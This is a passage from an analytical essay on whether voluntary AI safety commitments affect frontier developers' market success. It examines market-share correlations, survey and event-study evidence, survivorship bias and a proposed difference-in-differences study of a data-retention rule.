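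Changes among paying businesses can support the claim that commitments hurt firms or the claim that they help, depending on the period chosen. In October 2026, xAI gained 2.2 points, Anthropic about 1 point and OpenAI none. Anthropic has the best safety score of the three and xAI the worst, so ρ for that month is −0.5. Over the year to October, however, Anthropic gained 28 points and OpenAI none. xAI ended the year at 6.3 percent, so it gained at most 6.3 points. Assuming it gained something, ρ for the year is +0.5.

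The yearly figure is better than the monthly one, because one month's gain may reflect a single product launch. Neither figure shows why a firm grew. In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, a vice president at Sensor Tower attributes Claude's growth to demand from professionals, researchers and programmers, and doesn't mention safety.

### Research on responsible AI and profits

A larger body of research covers ordinary companies that build or use AI. A commitment can affect profits only if it changes what employees do and that change then affects sales or costs. Most of this evidence is about whether commitments change what employees do.

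Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, who set priorities for a product and coordinate the teams that build it, and surveyed another 303. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI and the organisation had principles for it, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. Managers could take steps that required few resources on their own, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting private data, but they generally needed the organisation's backing for steps that required more, such as an audit or a delayed launch.

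If the multiple of 14 refers to odds, which the survey's main statistical method normally estimates, then managers with support from above are less than 14 times as likely to follow a practice as those without it. For example, if 20 percent of managers without support follow a practice, their odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 14 to 4, or 78 percent. Managers with support would then be about four times as likely to follow the practice, which is still a large difference.

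Another limit is that the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel and described their own behaviour, so people who like their employer may have reported both better leadership and better practices. Anyone in product management who used generative AI at work could take part, and most respondents presumably don't work for a frontier developer. The results suggest that promises backed by leaders change conduct in ordinary companies. Smith and colleagues did not measure profits, so they can't say whether the companies that delayed a launch lost money as a result.

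Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by Bain and IBM as showing that firms that invest in responsible AI and governance can adopt AI faster. But well-run companies are likely to have both good governance and fast adoption, so one may not cause the other. Bain and IBM also sell advice on adopting AI. And the results concern AI developers' customers, who may benefit from a developer's caution even if it slows the developer down.

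#### Share prices

Event studies would address profits more directly. An event study compares a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement, and treats the difference as investors' estimate of what the announcement was worth. But the method requires publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, 2026, while OpenAI's don't trade publicly.

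Alphabet has been listed for years, but it is so large that ordinary price movements would hide the effect of one AI commitment. A promise that cost Google $10 billion in future profit would lower the value of a $4 trillion company by 0.25 percent. If the shares typically move 1.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, it would take about 144 similar announcements to distinguish the average effect from zero. Google has made far fewer promises than that, and it often publishes them alongside new products, which also move the price.

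#### Corporate responsibility in general

Studies of corporate responsibility outside AI offer a rough comparison. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 of them in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009). The average correlation between a company's social and financial performance was 0.13, which means that one accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. The effect was stronger for misdeeds that became public. If AI resembled other industries, we would expect good behaviour to make little difference to profits on average and exposed bad behaviour to make more. But few of those companies competed in a market where the leading product changes every few months, and giving to charity or running clean factories is very different from promising to delay one's main product.

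None of these studies looks at frontier developers separately. They make it less likely that acting responsibly ruins companies in general, but they don't show what happens to a firm that stops training a model while its rivals continue.

### Why high scorers might lead anyway

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation, since firms that can pay for safety teams and long reports can also pay for the computing power that wins customers. The two firms with the highest safety scores also have two of the best models. In November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capability index and was only three points behind it on Artificial Analysis. If customers buy the best model and the richest firms also publish the most about safety, the correlation ρ will be positive even if every commitment loses some business for the firm that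 makes it.

Distribution also makes user numbers harder to compare. About 81 percent of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 61 percent of Claude's and 56 percent of Grok's, according to Business Standard. Google doesn't have the advantage of making the operating system on iPhones and iPads. Gemini still ranked second there by downloads in the first five months of 2026, so Android doesn't explain all of its success.

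A firm's success or failure in the market can also affect its score. Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff, and at the end of that year Inflection scored 37 percent, far below the six other early signatories. A company that has lost most of its staff publishes fewer safety documents. In a comparison of scores with market success, Inflection would look like a careless firm that did badly, although its collapse may have caused the low score.

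The timing of a scorecard makes this problem worse. The July safety index covers documents published up to June, after many of the market changes it might be used to explain. A newly successful firm can hire a safety team and appear in the next edition as a responsible leader. Comparing earlier scores with later growth helps, but a firm's prospects may have influenced its earlier score too.

Firms that fail often disappear from the data. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index mainly by the strength of their models on a public leaderboard in April 2026, though it kept DeepSeek for its continued investment and wanted at least one company from each of three continents. Suppose there are ten careful and ten careless developers, and caution is such a disadvantage that eight of the careful ones fail but only four of the careless ones do. An index of survivors would contain two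 careful firms and six careless ones. If the two careful firms were unusually well funded, they might even lead, and caution would look like an advantage. Studies of market pioneers that surveyed only surviving businesses had the same flaw.

Rankings also can't show a retreat by the whole industry. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. If competition pushed all four to loosen their promises equally, their order and ρ would stay the same. The correlation would look reassuring even though the industry was behaving as pessimists predict.

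Finally, a safety score does not measure restraint. Firms earn credit on many indicators for steps that are easy for a large company, such as publishing its chatbot's instructions, signing a code or offering bounties for reported flaws. The claim that commitments hurt firms concerns promises to delay a model, refuse a customer or make a product less convenient. Anthropic kept first place in the index after it gave up its unconditional promise to pause, so a firm can evidently score well without the kind of commitment most likely to make it lose its lead.

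### A better test

A study needs about 85 firms to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but only a few dozen companies in the world train large models, and most of them are far from the frontier. Researchers would do better to study individual commitments. They would record when each one was made and what it required, and estimate, before the outcome was known, how much business it put at risk. They would then follow every firm that made or declined such a commitment, including those that later failed.

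The next step is to compare customers whom a commitment affected with customers whom it didn't. Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5 would suit this method. Businesses with zero-retention agreements had to give up that protection to use the model, while other businesses had no such agreement to lose. Suppose spending on Anthropic rose from $100 to $115 in the first group after the rule began, and from $100 to $135 in the second. The estimated effect is

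(115 − 100) − (135 − 100) = −20

so the rule reduced spending by $20, even though it rose in both groups. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Because both groups bought from the same firm, the firm's fame, funding and prices affected both and mostly cancel out.

The estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Banks and law firms are probably overrepresented in the first group, and they may adopt new models more slowly regardless of the rules. Researchers could check whether spending in the two groups grew by the same amount before June. They could also compare the groups' spending on OpenAI. If it rose by $20 more in the first group, the lost business probably went to a rival, as the claim about losing the lead requires. If it changed by the same amount in both groups, those customers probably just bought less AI.

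A result for one rule at one firm would still be weak evidence about other rules or firms, so researchers would need to repeat the study for delays, refused uses and identity checks at several developers. They should also publish their measures and dates in advance, since looking at a month or a year of the same data can lead to opposite conclusions. Ramp and OpenRouter already hold much of the spending data, but only the developers know which customers had which agreements. A developer would have a reason to publish evidence that its safeguards drove customers away if it were campaigning for shared rules, and to withhold it if it were trying to reassure investors.
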